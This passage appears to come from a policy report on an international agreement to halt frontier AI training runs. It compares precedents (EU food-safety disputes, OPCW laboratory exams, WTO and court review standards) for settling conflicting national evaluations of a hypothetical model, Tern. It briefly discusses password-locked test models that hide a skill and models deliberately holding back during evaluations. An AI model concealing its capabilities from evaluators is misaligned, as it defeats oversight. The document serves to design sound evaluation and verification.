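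Official Chinese statements have been more political than technical. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, 2026). He made the claim in an article, not a test report. In November, Britain's cyber agency predicted that China would often use AI for hacking by 2028. China's foreign ministry replied that the UK had "long politicized cybersecurity issues" and called for new rules under the United Nations (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026). Beijing could make the same complaint about a trigger finding it disliked, although this exchange was not about a model evaluation.

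### How the EU handles conflicting food-safety science

Article 30 of the EU's Regulation 178/2002 sets out what happens when official scientific bodies disagree about food. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must watch for conflicts between its opinions and those of similar bodies. If it finds one, it must contact the other body, make sure both have all the relevant information and identify the points in dispute. If a substantive conflict remains with another EU agency, a scientific committee of the European Commission or a member state's authority, the two bodies must work together either to resolve it or to produce a public joint document that explains the contested science and the uncertainties in the data.

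EFSA and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment used the procedure in 2023 for bisphenol A, a chemical then common in food packaging. EFSA's safe daily intake was a thousand times lower than the German institute's. They still disagreed afterward, but they published a joint report explaining why. The Commission could therefore see what the scientists disagreed about before it decided, at the end of 2024, to ban the chemical from most materials that touch food.

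In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. The two agencies had looked at different evidence. IARC used publicly available studies, including studies of commercial weedkillers that contain glyphosate and other ingredients. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also considered unpublished studies from manufacturers.

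IARC is not an EU or national body, so Article 30 did not oblige it to write a joint document with EFSA, and the two never resolved their disagreement. The European Chemicals Agency then assessed the substance, in effect as a third institute, and in March 2017 its experts found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. In November 2017, 18 of the 28 member states voted to renew its approval, but only for five years. When the approval came up for renewal again in 2023, the member states could not reach the required majority for or against. The Commission renewed it for ten years, until December 2033, although IARC had not changed its classification.

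A political decision ended the dispute, and the first renewal alone took more than two and a half years after IARC's finding. A halt agreement could copy the duty to explain a disagreement, but that duty would have to bind every institute whose finding counts and carry deadlines of days.

### Five ways to settle a disagreement

In the borderline version of Tern, the home state's institute found "not crossed" on day 30 and a rival state's institute found "crossed". An agreement could handle this disagreement with any of five rules, but a determined state could manipulate all of them.

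| Rule | A state that wants to halt a rival could | A state that wants to protect its company could |
|---|---|---|
| Joint retest | Insist on unrealistic help for the model | Argue about the protocol until the run ends |
| Third institute | Push for an ally | Give that institute poor access |
| Averaging | Report an inflated score | Report a deflated score |
| More cautious finding prevails | Find "crossed" on thin evidence | Keep unfriendly institutes from testing |
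| Referral upward with the disagreement recorded | Invent a disagreement about a harmless model | Bury the panel in doubts and secret annexes |

Averaging is the weakest of the five. Suppose the agreement sets the threshold at seven correct laboratory steps out of ten. If the home institute measures six and the rival's institute measures seven, the average is 6.5 and training continues. If the rival's institute reports eight, the average reaches seven and the run stops. The home institute can then report five to bring the average back below seven. With three institutes, the middle score is harder to manipulate. If two honestly report six and seven, the third cannot move the result outside that range. But the middle score may understate what the model can do. On the 2024 reading test it was 77.5, although the Americans had shown that the model could reach 82.7.

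Letting the more cautious finding prevail makes better use of a high score. Like the rule that lets any layer stop a run, this approach produces more false alarms but fewer misses. It also gives every institute a veto over other countries' training runs. The approach would be much safer if a finding of "crossed" counted only when another institute could reproduce the result with the same set-up.

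A joint retest can help show why two institutes reached different findings. Each institute would run both its own set-up and the other's on the same checkpoint, verified by its hash. If the home institute gets the other's result when using the other's prompts and tools, they no longer disagree about the measurement, only about what it means. If it gets a different result, they should look for a bug, as the three institutes did in 2024. The agreement could include a default protocol that applies if the two sides have not settled on one within five days, which would remove most of the benefit of stalling. The protocol should also limit how much extra training testers may give the model, because enough training on a dangerous task could create the ability they are meant to measure.

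The exchange would require institutes to share more than they may want to. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) recommends that the British and American institutes share general testing standards freely with the network but decide case by case whether to share detailed methods, because these could help a malicious user. Under this proposal, the institutes would not share results or model access before a model's release by default. Jointly deciding that a halt trigger has been reached would require sharing all of these before release, so states would have to agree in advance on what to exchange.

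If the two institutes cannot reproduce each other's results, a third could run both set-ups. The agreement should require that this institute be chosen by lot from a list both sides accepted before the dispute, and that it get the same access as the home institute. The list might be short. Singapore's institute is experienced in joint testing and might be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, but other candidates would first have to show that they are qualified to run such tests.

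If the institutes still disagreed about what "serious help" means, they would have to refer the case upward with a joint document like the one in Article 30. Each should write and sign its own reasons and state what result would change its mind. That would make it harder for a state to hide a weak argument behind a long list of uncertainties. A fixed deadline would also help. If one institute missed it, the panel could proceed on the other's account.

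Going through the retest, the third institute and the referral in turn would take too long for Tern. If the retest took 15 days, the third institute another 15 and the panel a month, the ruling would arrive on day 90, when training is due to end. The institutes should therefore skip the third institute whenever the home institute reproduces the rival's result, bringing the ruling forward to day 75. That schedule is still optimistic if the retest needs a new trial with volunteers.

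## Accrediting national evaluators and recognising each other's results

An international body that ruled on Tern would rely on tests run by others. It could ask for one test to be repeated, but it could not repeat every test in a national institute's file, so it would need to know in advance whose measurements to trust. Accreditation would give it a list of competent evaluators, and mutual recognition would commit states to accept those evaluators' results. Ordinary testing laboratories have used both for decades, as have laboratories that test for chemical weapons.

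### How ordinary laboratories earn recognition

The starting point is ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size (ISO/IEC 2017). A national accreditation body sends assessors to check that a laboratory meets the standard for the tests it wants to offer. Accreditation covers only those tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water would need separate accreditation to measure pesticides.

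Accreditation bodies also have to be checked, and they check each other under another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. The procedures of the Asia-Pacific group, APAC (2026), require an applicant to have been fully operational for at least three years. A team from other accreditation bodies reads the applicant's documents and watches its assessors at work, and a council of members decides whether to admit it. The team leader should not come from an organisation that the applicant's staff have recently evaluated, which makes it harder to trade favours.

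APAC re-evaluates each member at least every four years, or sooner after a significant change. Members must report changes in their senior staff and in their relationship with government. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have covered much of what happened to the American institute in 2026. APAC can suspend a member, normally for up to six months, or withdraw its recognition. A member that loses recognition can appeal. If the appeal fails, it usually has to wait two years before reapplying.

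Two organisations, ILAC and IAF, ran the worldwide recognition arrangements until the end of 2025. A single organisation replaced them on 1 January 2026 and took the name Global ACI in April (Global ACI, 2026). Its members agree to treat each other's accreditation as equivalent. Existing accreditations remain valid during the change (IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). The system covers more than 70,000 testing and calibration laboratories (BIPM's *Global ACI*). A Swiss test report can be accepted in South Korea or the United States without further testing (Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network*).

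But this agreement is between accreditation bodies and does not oblige a government to accept a foreign report. A halt agreement would have to bind the states themselves. It should also limit recognition to the evaluators' measurements and leave the panel to decide what counts as "serious help".

### Laboratories that test for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, already has a similar system. When its inspectors collect samples after a suspected attack, national laboratories analyse them, and their results contribute to an international finding.

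In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for analysing environmental samples such as soil (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). The United States, China and Russia had two each, and Iran had one. A designated laboratory must be accredited, under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent, to analyse chemical warfare agents. The OPCW also runs proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organisers know. A designated laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and done well in the last three it took.

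The latest exam ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples, adding seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the answers. In these exams, each sample comes with a clean "blank" of similar material and a control containing other known chemicals, according to slides by Atas, who heads a designated laboratory in Turkey. A scientist at the British laboratory said that participants have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results (Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*). OPCW (2026) lists the grades of the 25 regular participants:

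| Grade | Chemicals identified with enough supporting data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | More than it missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

The Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were not good enough to support any of these identifications. The exam also showed where the laboratories' weaknesses overlap, since nine of the 25 lacked sufficient data for the same chemical, but nobody has comparable information about AI evaluators.

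Participants discuss the draft results with OPCW staff and have two weeks to comment. A laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy in writing, or it cannot take the next exam.

To keep its status, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three exams. If it falls short, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and either way stops sending it real samples. Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026, presumably one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, since these were the only designated laboratories with a C or D in their recent results. The Japanese laboratory's last three grades were C, C and B, so under the usual rule it needs two A's in a row, which would take about a year at two exams a year. Separate rules apply to biomedical samples, such as blood. An Australian government scientist said that a laboratory must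 pass two consecutive exams to qualify and then loses its designation if it fails one (Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*).

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample taken off-site. The OPCW gives the samples new codes before sending them out, according to Atas. It does not reveal which laboratories it used, and all work under strict confidentiality agreements (OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*). A government that wanted to influence a result would have trouble knowing whom to pressure, and would need the same false result from at least two laboratories.

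### Samples with known answers for AI evaluators

The AI equivalent of a spiked sample is a model whose abilities the organisers already know. The small models with a planted harmless skill, suggested earlier for measuring error rates, could also serve as exam samples. To make the exam harder, organisers could train a model to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password. An institute that reported "no ability" would have missed the skill. A similar model without the skill would be the blank.

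Organisers could also use older models that many people have already tested. These are more realistic because their abilities came from ordinary training, but the correct answer is less certain. An institute might recognise the model and look up its scores. Further training could disguise the model but might also change its abilities.

Other exams could test a single step of an evaluator's work. Every institute could grade the same few hundred transcripts, which a panel of experts had already graded. This exam would be cheap to run, and grading was one of the steps that caused problems in the network's joint exercises. Organisers could also plant a bug in a test environment and see which institutes noticed it.

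The OPCW gives no credit for unsupported answers, and the same rule would work well for AI evaluations. An institute should earn a point only if it shares its prompts, tools and transcripts so that others can reproduce its result.

The OPCW's pass mark is harder to copy. Suppose each exam contains seven models with a planted skill, and an institute has the same independent chance of finding each one. Its chance of an A is that detection rate to the seventh power, and the chance of a pass is the chance of three A's or of two A's and a B:

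| Detection rate | Chance of an A in one exam | Chance of a pass over three exams |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 6% |
| 90% | 48% | 36% |
| 95% | 70% | 72% |
| 99% | 93% | 98% |

The national institute in the earlier worked example detected 80% of crossings, so it would almost never qualify. Organisers could choose easier models, but then passing would be weak evidence that an institute can judge a borderline model like Tern. It would be better to lower the pass mark and give the international panel each institute's measured detection rate. The panel can still use a finding from an institute that misses one crossing in five, as long as it knows the miss rate. The exam also needs plenty of blanks, because otherwise an institute that called every model dangerous would get full marks.

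### Access and secrecy

Inspectors can divide a soil sample among laboratories, but sending each institute a copy of a model's weights would be too risky. The institutes would probably test models on the developer's machines or at a secure site run by the international body.

That makes the OPCW's anonymity hard to reproduce. A developer can see who logs in to its machines, unless the international body relays the connection. The testers can often guess whose model they have from its writing style or by asking it.

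Security clearance is a bigger difference between chemical laboratories and AI institutes. A chemical laboratory has to identify a substance, whereas an institute testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons needs secret weapons knowledge. Each government grants its own clearances for that knowledge, and an American clearance does not give access to Chinese files. Foreign evaluators could not watch a classified test, so they could accredit an institute only for tests on harmless equivalents, and the accreditation should state that limit.

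More openness about methods would help. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who helped to establish the American institute, wants it to publish a set of tests alongside the government's classified cyber benchmark. Some people object that this would show adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust the new post-quantum standards because the government developed them openly. This comparison works for test methods, but individual questions need to stay secret while they are in use. Evaluators could release the questions afterwards, as the OPCW does when it names the seven chemicals after its exam.

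### Which institutes could qualify now

Few institutes have much record of running joint tests themselves. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as requiring freedom of judgement, the ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. They coded the role each of the network's ten members played in its three published joint exercises, producing 29 records. For each record, they noted whether the institute led the work, designed new parts of it, or only translated, annotated and analysed. They also noted whether it ran the main tests, ran its own tests, or had no recorded runs.

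Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, and no other member did so in more than two. If the network adopted the OPCW's minimum of three exams and counted these exercises as exams, only those two would meet it. But the published reports may leave out some work, and an institute may have chosen a smaller role. The exercises were also not exams, so running a model in one does not show that an institute did it well.

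Money is only part of the explanation, since Canada is rich and, like Kenya, has no recorded runs. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. African teams had high independence in only two, where they controlled both the design and the computing resources. Teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence, partly because the study's definition of independence includes the ability to run tests. One medical project needed only a single ordinary graphics card for its computing, but a Spanish team did the analysis while the African hospitals supplied scans.

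An accreditation scheme that rewarded past experience would therefore favour the institutes that already lead. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The OPCW helps newcomers by pairing laboratories for training and by letting them take an exam as trial participants without a grade, as Kenya and Tanzania did in the latest one.

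### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Some states may rely on private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would, and these evaluators would need accreditation too. The bill would let developers choose their assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they audit.

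A halt agreement would have to make the scheme mandatory, because a developer that feared a finding of "crossed" would otherwise stay out. An American clearinghouse would not reassure China, so the international body could assign the evaluators itself, much as the OPCW's Director-General selects laboratories.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. They would also grade each audit on their four-level assurance scale. Level 1, the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for leading companies.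 They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

An international panel would need to know both the evaluator's accreditation and the assurance level of the audit. Even an excellent institute can produce only a weak result from three days of ordinary chat access to Tern. Each referral should therefore state the assurance level, and a finding of "not crossed" at level 1 should carry little weight, because the company may have left something out.

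### Would accreditation freeze immature methods?

Accreditation is slow, and AI testing is a new field. Taylor notes that companies release frontier AI every six months, while APAC can leave four years between evaluations. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry. For a similar reason, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance.

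This is a good reason not to accredit an institute for following a prescribed procedure. It is a weaker objection to exams like the OPCW's, which test whether a laboratory finds the chemicals and can prove it. If someone invented a better way to bring out hidden abilities, organisers could include models in the next exam that only the new technique exposes, and institutes that had not adopted it would lose marks. For this to work, accreditation would have to last months rather than years.

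Institutes would still prepare for the exam, and a planted skill might be easier to find than one acquired in ordinary training. Organisers would need new ways of hiding skills each time. They would also need an interim list of evaluators, since accreditation systems take time to build. The OPCW, for example, adopted its first rules on designation in May 1997 and its guidelines for laboratories handling real samples in June 2000.

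### Would a state accept a rival's laboratory?

The US government would have to accept a Chinese institute's measurements of an American model, and vice versa. The OPCW's list shows that rivals can at least belong to one system. In the latest exam, laboratories from the United States, China, Russia and Iran all got A's. Some in China are also interested in a common approach to AI. The World Internet Conference report calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", although it does not speak for the Chinese government.

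A member state may still reject a result it dislikes. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that the designated laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, had found a different agent, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW replied that a BZ precursor was in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to check the quality of the work, but this explanation did not persuade Russia.

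An exam also tests an institute's competence but not its honesty. An institute could get an A and later distort a result because its government wanted a rival's training run stopped. The best protection is to use at least two institutes, as the OPCW does. A halt agreement could assign each disputed model to one institute that the model's home state trusts and one that it does not, with a neutral third if they disagree.

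States might also demand the right to exclude some evaluators in advance. The OPCW could manage with a few exclusions because it has laboratories in 24 countries. An AI body would probably start with the eight network members that have run models in a joint exercise, none of which is Chinese. A handful of exclusions could leave it with nobody to test the checkpoint.

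## How closely an international body should re-examine a national finding

Accreditation can show that an institute tests well in general, but the institute can still get a particular model wrong. If Tern's home institute signs "not crossed" and others object, the international panel's standard of review determines how much of the institute's work it redoes. Cai, in *Between Intensive Care and the Crematorium*, describes the standard used in trade disputes as expressing the balance of power between sovereign nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The more of the work the panel redoes, the less the decision rests with national governments.

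### From fresh examination to near-automatic acceptance

The most intrusive standard is fresh examination, which lawyers call *de novo* review. The panel looks at all the evidence again and replaces the institute's finding with its own whenever it disagrees. In a reasonableness review, the panel asks whether a competent institute could have reached the finding on this evidence, even if the panel would have decided differently. Under near-automatic acceptance, the panel checks only that the right institute tested the right checkpoint and followed the agreed procedure.

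Each standard of review needs a different record. For a fresh examination, the panel needs the whole file and someone who can run new tests on the checkpoint. It can review reasonableness from documents alone, but they have to explain the institute's choices, such as why volunteers had three hours, and list the methods the testers rejected. For near-automatic acceptance, the panel needs only a signed finding, the checkpoint's hash and a log of the procedure.

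Most institutes have had little reason to explain their findings in that much detail, because the findings bind nobody and do not have to be written as decisions that someone might appeal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

### Reviewing the work: hormones and whales

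In the 1990s the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. WTO rules require such a ban to be based on a risk assessment. The Europeans argued that in complex scientific cases a WTO dispute panel should uphold a national assessment as long as it was reasonable. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from the panels, rejected that argument. It also rejected the alternative of having panels examine the matter afresh, a task for which it thought them "poorly suited", and told them to make an "objective assessment of the facts".

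The Europeans lost, commissioned 17 studies and issued a new directive permanently banning meat from cattle treated with one hormone, oestradiol. The Americans and Canadians kept their trade sanctions, and the dispute went to a new panel, which consulted six scientists. The panel sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best supported. It concluded that the European risk assessment was inadequate.

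In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed the panel. It ruled that a panel should decide only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. A panel must first identify the science behind the measure and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. It then checks that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results are enough to justify the measure. A government may rely on a minority scientific view. A panel may consult experts on these steps, but it may not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

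The Appellate Body then found the panel's analysis so flawed, and the facts so contested, that it could not rule on whether the ban was lawful, ten years after its first ruling. A halt agreement would not work if disputes ended this way, so its panel would need the power to order new tests. That panel might also be better suited than a trade panel to examine the evidence afresh, if its members included experienced model testers.

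The International Court of Justice examined a government's science more closely in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The whaling convention lets a state issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", despite a moratorium on commercial whaling. From 2005, under its JARPA II programme, Japan set annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the programme was not research.

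The court held that the answer could not depend simply on Japan's own view. It asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges did not rule on whether the aims were worthwhile or whether Japan had chosen the best methods.

The court accepted that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, was broadly scientific but found that its catch numbers did not fit its aims. Japan had killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons, yet it never revised the targets or the aims. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and use non-lethal methods more. Experts called by both sides agreed that Japan had not been transparent about how it set the minke target. The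 court voted twelve to four to order Japan to revoke the permits.

The missing explanations were much of the problem. An AI institute would create the same problem if its file gave test results without explaining its choice of time limit, tools or number of attempts.

### Reviewing the state: Libya and Britain

The International Criminal Court (ICC) must leave a case to a country that is already investigating or prosecuting it, unless that country is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. After the 2011 revolution, Libya wanted to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the former leader's son, and Abdullah Al-Senussi, whom prosecutors linked to killings by the security forces. The court was also pursuing both men.

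The ICC reached opposite decisions in the two cases. For Al-Senussi, Libya produced witness statements, written orders, medical records and flight documents, according to the court's summary in *Letter dated 19 March 2014 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2014). Al-Senussi was in government custody, and the judges saw no sign that Libya was trying to shield him. They left the case to Libya in October 2013, and the appeals judges agreed in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014). For Gaddafi, Libya had shown only a few scattered pieces of evidence. The court kept that case, and its appeals judges confirmed the decision in May 2014 (ICC, 2014). One appeals judge thought Libya was investigating the same case but had failed to get custody of Gaddafi, according to *Gaddafi Must Be Tried in The Hague, Says ICC* (2014).

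A willing state can meet this standard despite doing poor work. Al-Senussi had no lawyer during the investigation, and the judges attributed this to the security situation rather than bad faith. The Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society* reports that Amnesty International called the final decision "deeply alarming". As a partial remedy, the court's prosecutor can ask for a review if new facts undermine the decision.

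The European Court of Human Rights gives governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning room to make their own judgements, which varies with the question. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain declared a public emergency and detained foreign terrorism suspects without charge. Three of the men who complained in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* had spent about three years and three months in detention.

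The court gave Britain wide discretion to decide whether there was an emergency. It accepted that there was one, although no other country in the European human rights system had suspended its obligations over al-Qaeda, and noted that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". It gave Britain less discretion over the detentions, which had to be "strictly required" by the emergency. Britain's highest court had already found that they were not, partly because British citizens who posed a similar threat stayed free. The European court would have departed from that ruling only if the British judges had misapplied the law or reached a manifestly unreasonable conclusion. It agreed with them and ruled against the government.

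### One clearance under each standard

Suppose Tern's home institute gives volunteers three hours and no web access. As in the earlier borderline case, they plan six of the ten laboratory steps correctly with Tern's help and four without it. The institute signs "not crossed". Its staff are competent, but they don't explain the time limit in the file. Two foreign institutes repeat the trial on the same checkpoint, giving everyone eight hours and web access. Their volunteers get eight steps right with Tern's help and still four without it, so both institutes doubt the clearance.

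| Standard | What the panel decides | Ruling on the clearance | What could change the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh examination | Whether Tern has crossed | Probably replaced with "crossed" | A retest that fails to reproduce the eight steps |
| Trade | Whether coherent reasoning and respectable science support it | Probably stands | A conclusion that goes well beyond what the institute tested |
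| Whaling | Whether the test design was reasonable for its stated aim | Set aside | A good recorded reason for three hours without web access |
| Criminal court | Whether the home state is willing and able to test genuinely | Stands | A minister's order to keep the trial short |
| Human rights | Whether the home state stayed within its margin | Probably stands | A national court's ruling against the clearance |

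The trade standard is less cautious here than in the beef hormone case, where it protected a government that had found a danger and wanted to act on it. This time the government has found no danger, so the same deference protects the risky activity. A minority opinion from qualified experts could be enough for Tern's training to continue.

The whaling standard works better if the agreement states what a test is for. If the aim is to find the most that Tern can do, a three-hour test without web access is hard to defend. But an institute that may choose its own aim can write "to measure typical use" and pass. Setting the clearance aside does not establish that Tern has crossed the threshold, so the agreement has to specify whether the model then counts as uncleared and how soon the institute must test it again.

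Under the criminal court's standard, five extra hours or two extra steps would hardly matter, because the panel would be checking whether the national process was a sham or had collapsed. This standard would catch a government that had ordered its institute to find nothing, or an institute that never got access to the model. The rule on new facts would still be useful, because every later checkpoint could count as a new fact.

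Under the human rights approach, the panel would give the home state wide discretion to decide what "serious help" means. It might look more closely at what the state did about the remaining risk, such as whether it required another test within ten days. But the European court gives governments this discretion because each is responsible for the life of its own nation. A pathogen made with Tern's help could kill people in every country, so the home state has a weaker claim to decide alone.

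The whaling standard is the best of the four for a disputed clearance, because it is the only one that lets the panel catch a badly designed test without becoming a testing institute itself.

### Should findings of danger get more deference than clearances?

A panel could accept a finding of "crossed" readily but examine "not crossed" closely, because a mistaken "not crossed" could do more harm. In its 1998 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body told panels to bear in mind that responsible governments act with prudence where human lives are at risk and the damage would be irreversible.

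Clearances are also harder to prove, and will likely become harder still. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a verification system would ideally include proof that testers have brought out a model's full abilities, even if the developer or the model was deliberately holding back. The paper warns that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

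Accuracy alone, however, is a reason to re-examine findings of "crossed" more closely than clearances. In the earlier worked example, 50 of every 1,000 models had crossed, and an institute detected 80% of them and raised false alarms on 5% of the rest. Only 46% of its findings of "crossed" would be right, compared with 99% of its clearances. If a check takes the same effort and corrects the same share of mistakes in both cases, the panel should spend its time on clearances only if a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false halt. That may well be true for biological weapons, but the panel would then have about 912 clearances to examine, compared with only 88 findings of "crossed".

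The panel can use objections from other institutes to decide which findings to review closely. If three institutes have these error rates and err independently, a clearance by the home institute is wrong 74% of the time when the other two find "crossed". The figure would be lower if the two objectors shared a faulty test. The panel could therefore accept most undisputed clearances after a brief check, examine a random sample of them in depth, and save its closest review for disputed ones.

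Deferring more to findings of "crossed" than to findings of "not crossed" invites governments to raise alarms strategically. A government that wanted to slow a rival's company would need only a plausible finding of "crossed", because the panel would have agreed not to examine it closely. Trade law has a similar problem, since a country can use a health scare to keep out foreign goods. Hoekman and Trachtman (2010) conclude from the 2008 hormone ruling that the main purpose of the WTO's health rules is to restrain discriminatory regulation.

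Those rules include a safeguard that a halt agreement could copy. A government may choose how cautious to be, but it may not vary its caution arbitrarily between similar situations if the result is discrimination or disguised protectionism. In Tern's case, a state that counts two extra steps as serious help would have to show that it judges its own companies' models the same way, and the panel could ask for its recent findings on them. This would not restrain a country with no frontier developers, because it would have no findings on its own companies to compare.

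Trade law also allows a government to take provisional measures on limited evidence, under four conditions that the WTO's Appellate Body set out. The evidence must be insufficient for a proper risk assessment, and the measure must be based on the pertinent information available. The government must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Similar conditions could apply to an alarm about Tern, so that it would lapse if the state that raised it did nothing to confirm it.

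The panel's deference could also depend on whose interests a finding serves. When a home institute finds that its own country's leading model has reached the halt trigger, it is acting against its government's commercial interest, so the panel can accept the finding almost automatically. A rival country's institute deserves similar trust when it clears the model, if it had full access. The panel should closely examine a home institute's clearance and a rival's finding that the trigger has been reached. To accept the rival's finding, it would need a result that another institute can reproduce, which is much easier to provide than proof that a model is safe.

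Close review of clearances has a drawback even when everyone is honest. If nobody can prove that an advanced model has shown its full abilities, a panel that insists on proof will stop every run that someone objects to. A reasonableness test avoids this because the institute only has to show that it made a serious attempt to draw out those abilities with the best methods available, but the test would let some dangerous models pass.

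### Evidence that a state keeps secret

The home institute may have based its clearance on a classified test that its government refuses to show the panel. The panel could then treat the clearance as unproven. It could go further and draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a sign that the results are bad.

When courts reject a state's claims, they often do so for lack of support, without finding that the state hid anything. The ICC, for example, kept the Gaddafi case because Libya had not supported its claims. If the agreement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue training, an unproven clearance is enough to stop Tern.

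International judges have been cautious about drawing adverse inferences when a state withholds evidence on grounds of secrecy. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain refused to give the International Court of Justice naval orders it had requested, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. But in the same judgment, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence against Albania, because British ships had struck mines in waters that only Albania controlled. A home state has similar control over a model that nobody else can test.

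How strongly a refusal suggests a bad result depends on how often governments with good results also refuse. Suppose governments withhold bad results 60% of the time and good results 30% of the time, the latter to protect weapons secrets. A refusal then doubles the odds that the model has crossed the threshold. This raises the chance only from about 1% to 2% for an undisputed clearance, and from 74% to 85% for the clearance that two foreign institutes dispute. An adverse inference can therefore support other evidence but should never be enough by itself to halt a run.

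An agreement could prevent some disputes by stating the consequence of a refusal in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires the parties to presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it trains beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation. Those limits are mostly amounts of computing, which inspectors can measure. A halt agreement could similarly presume that a model has reached the halt trigger if its home state denies the assigned testers access to the checkpoint. This is safer than basing the presumption on withheld documents, because a state may have good reason to protect a document about pathogens but has less reason to block a test on harmless equivalents. The draft also gives the United States and China a veto over its technical body's decisions, so either could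 block a finding based on such a presumption.

The British detention case suggests another way to handle secrets. The government showed its secret evidence of a terrorist threat to a special national tribunal, which agreed that there was an emergency. The European judges gave significant weight to the national courts' view because those courts were better placed to assess the evidence. A panel could do the same if an independent court in Tern's home state had seen the classified test and confirmed that it supported the clearance. The arrangement was credible partly because Britain's highest court then ruled against the government on the detentions. Washington would be unlikely to trust a Chinese court to rule against its own government on national security, and Beijing would probably be just as sceptical of an American one.

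Where the courts don't trust each other, the panel could offer to send observers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors could watch evaluations alongside the main researchers, although giving them enough access without creating security risks may be difficult. For Tern, the observers could watch the home institute repeat its trial on the registered checkpoint with eight hours and web access. They would not need to take away the weights or see the classified questions. If the home state refused even that, the panel would have much better grounds for an adverse inference than if the state had only withheld a document.

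## Bank risk models as a three-layer precedent

Large banks are in much the same position as Tern's developer. They measure their own risks, and a high figure costs them money. National supervisors check their methods. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, writes the standards and reviews how countries apply them. This arrangement has existed since about 2007, long enough for economists to measure how inaccurate the banks' own figures are.

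### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Owners often prefer to hold less of it, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money, so regulators set a minimum:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a risk weight and adding up the results. Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a bank held as much capital against a loan to a shaky company as against one to a solid company, and could charge the shaky company more interest. Basel II, the second agreement, let banks with approved models base the weights on their own estimates, above all the probability that a borrower will default within a year.

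The last two rows of this example use the risk weights that Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014) gives for an average loan.

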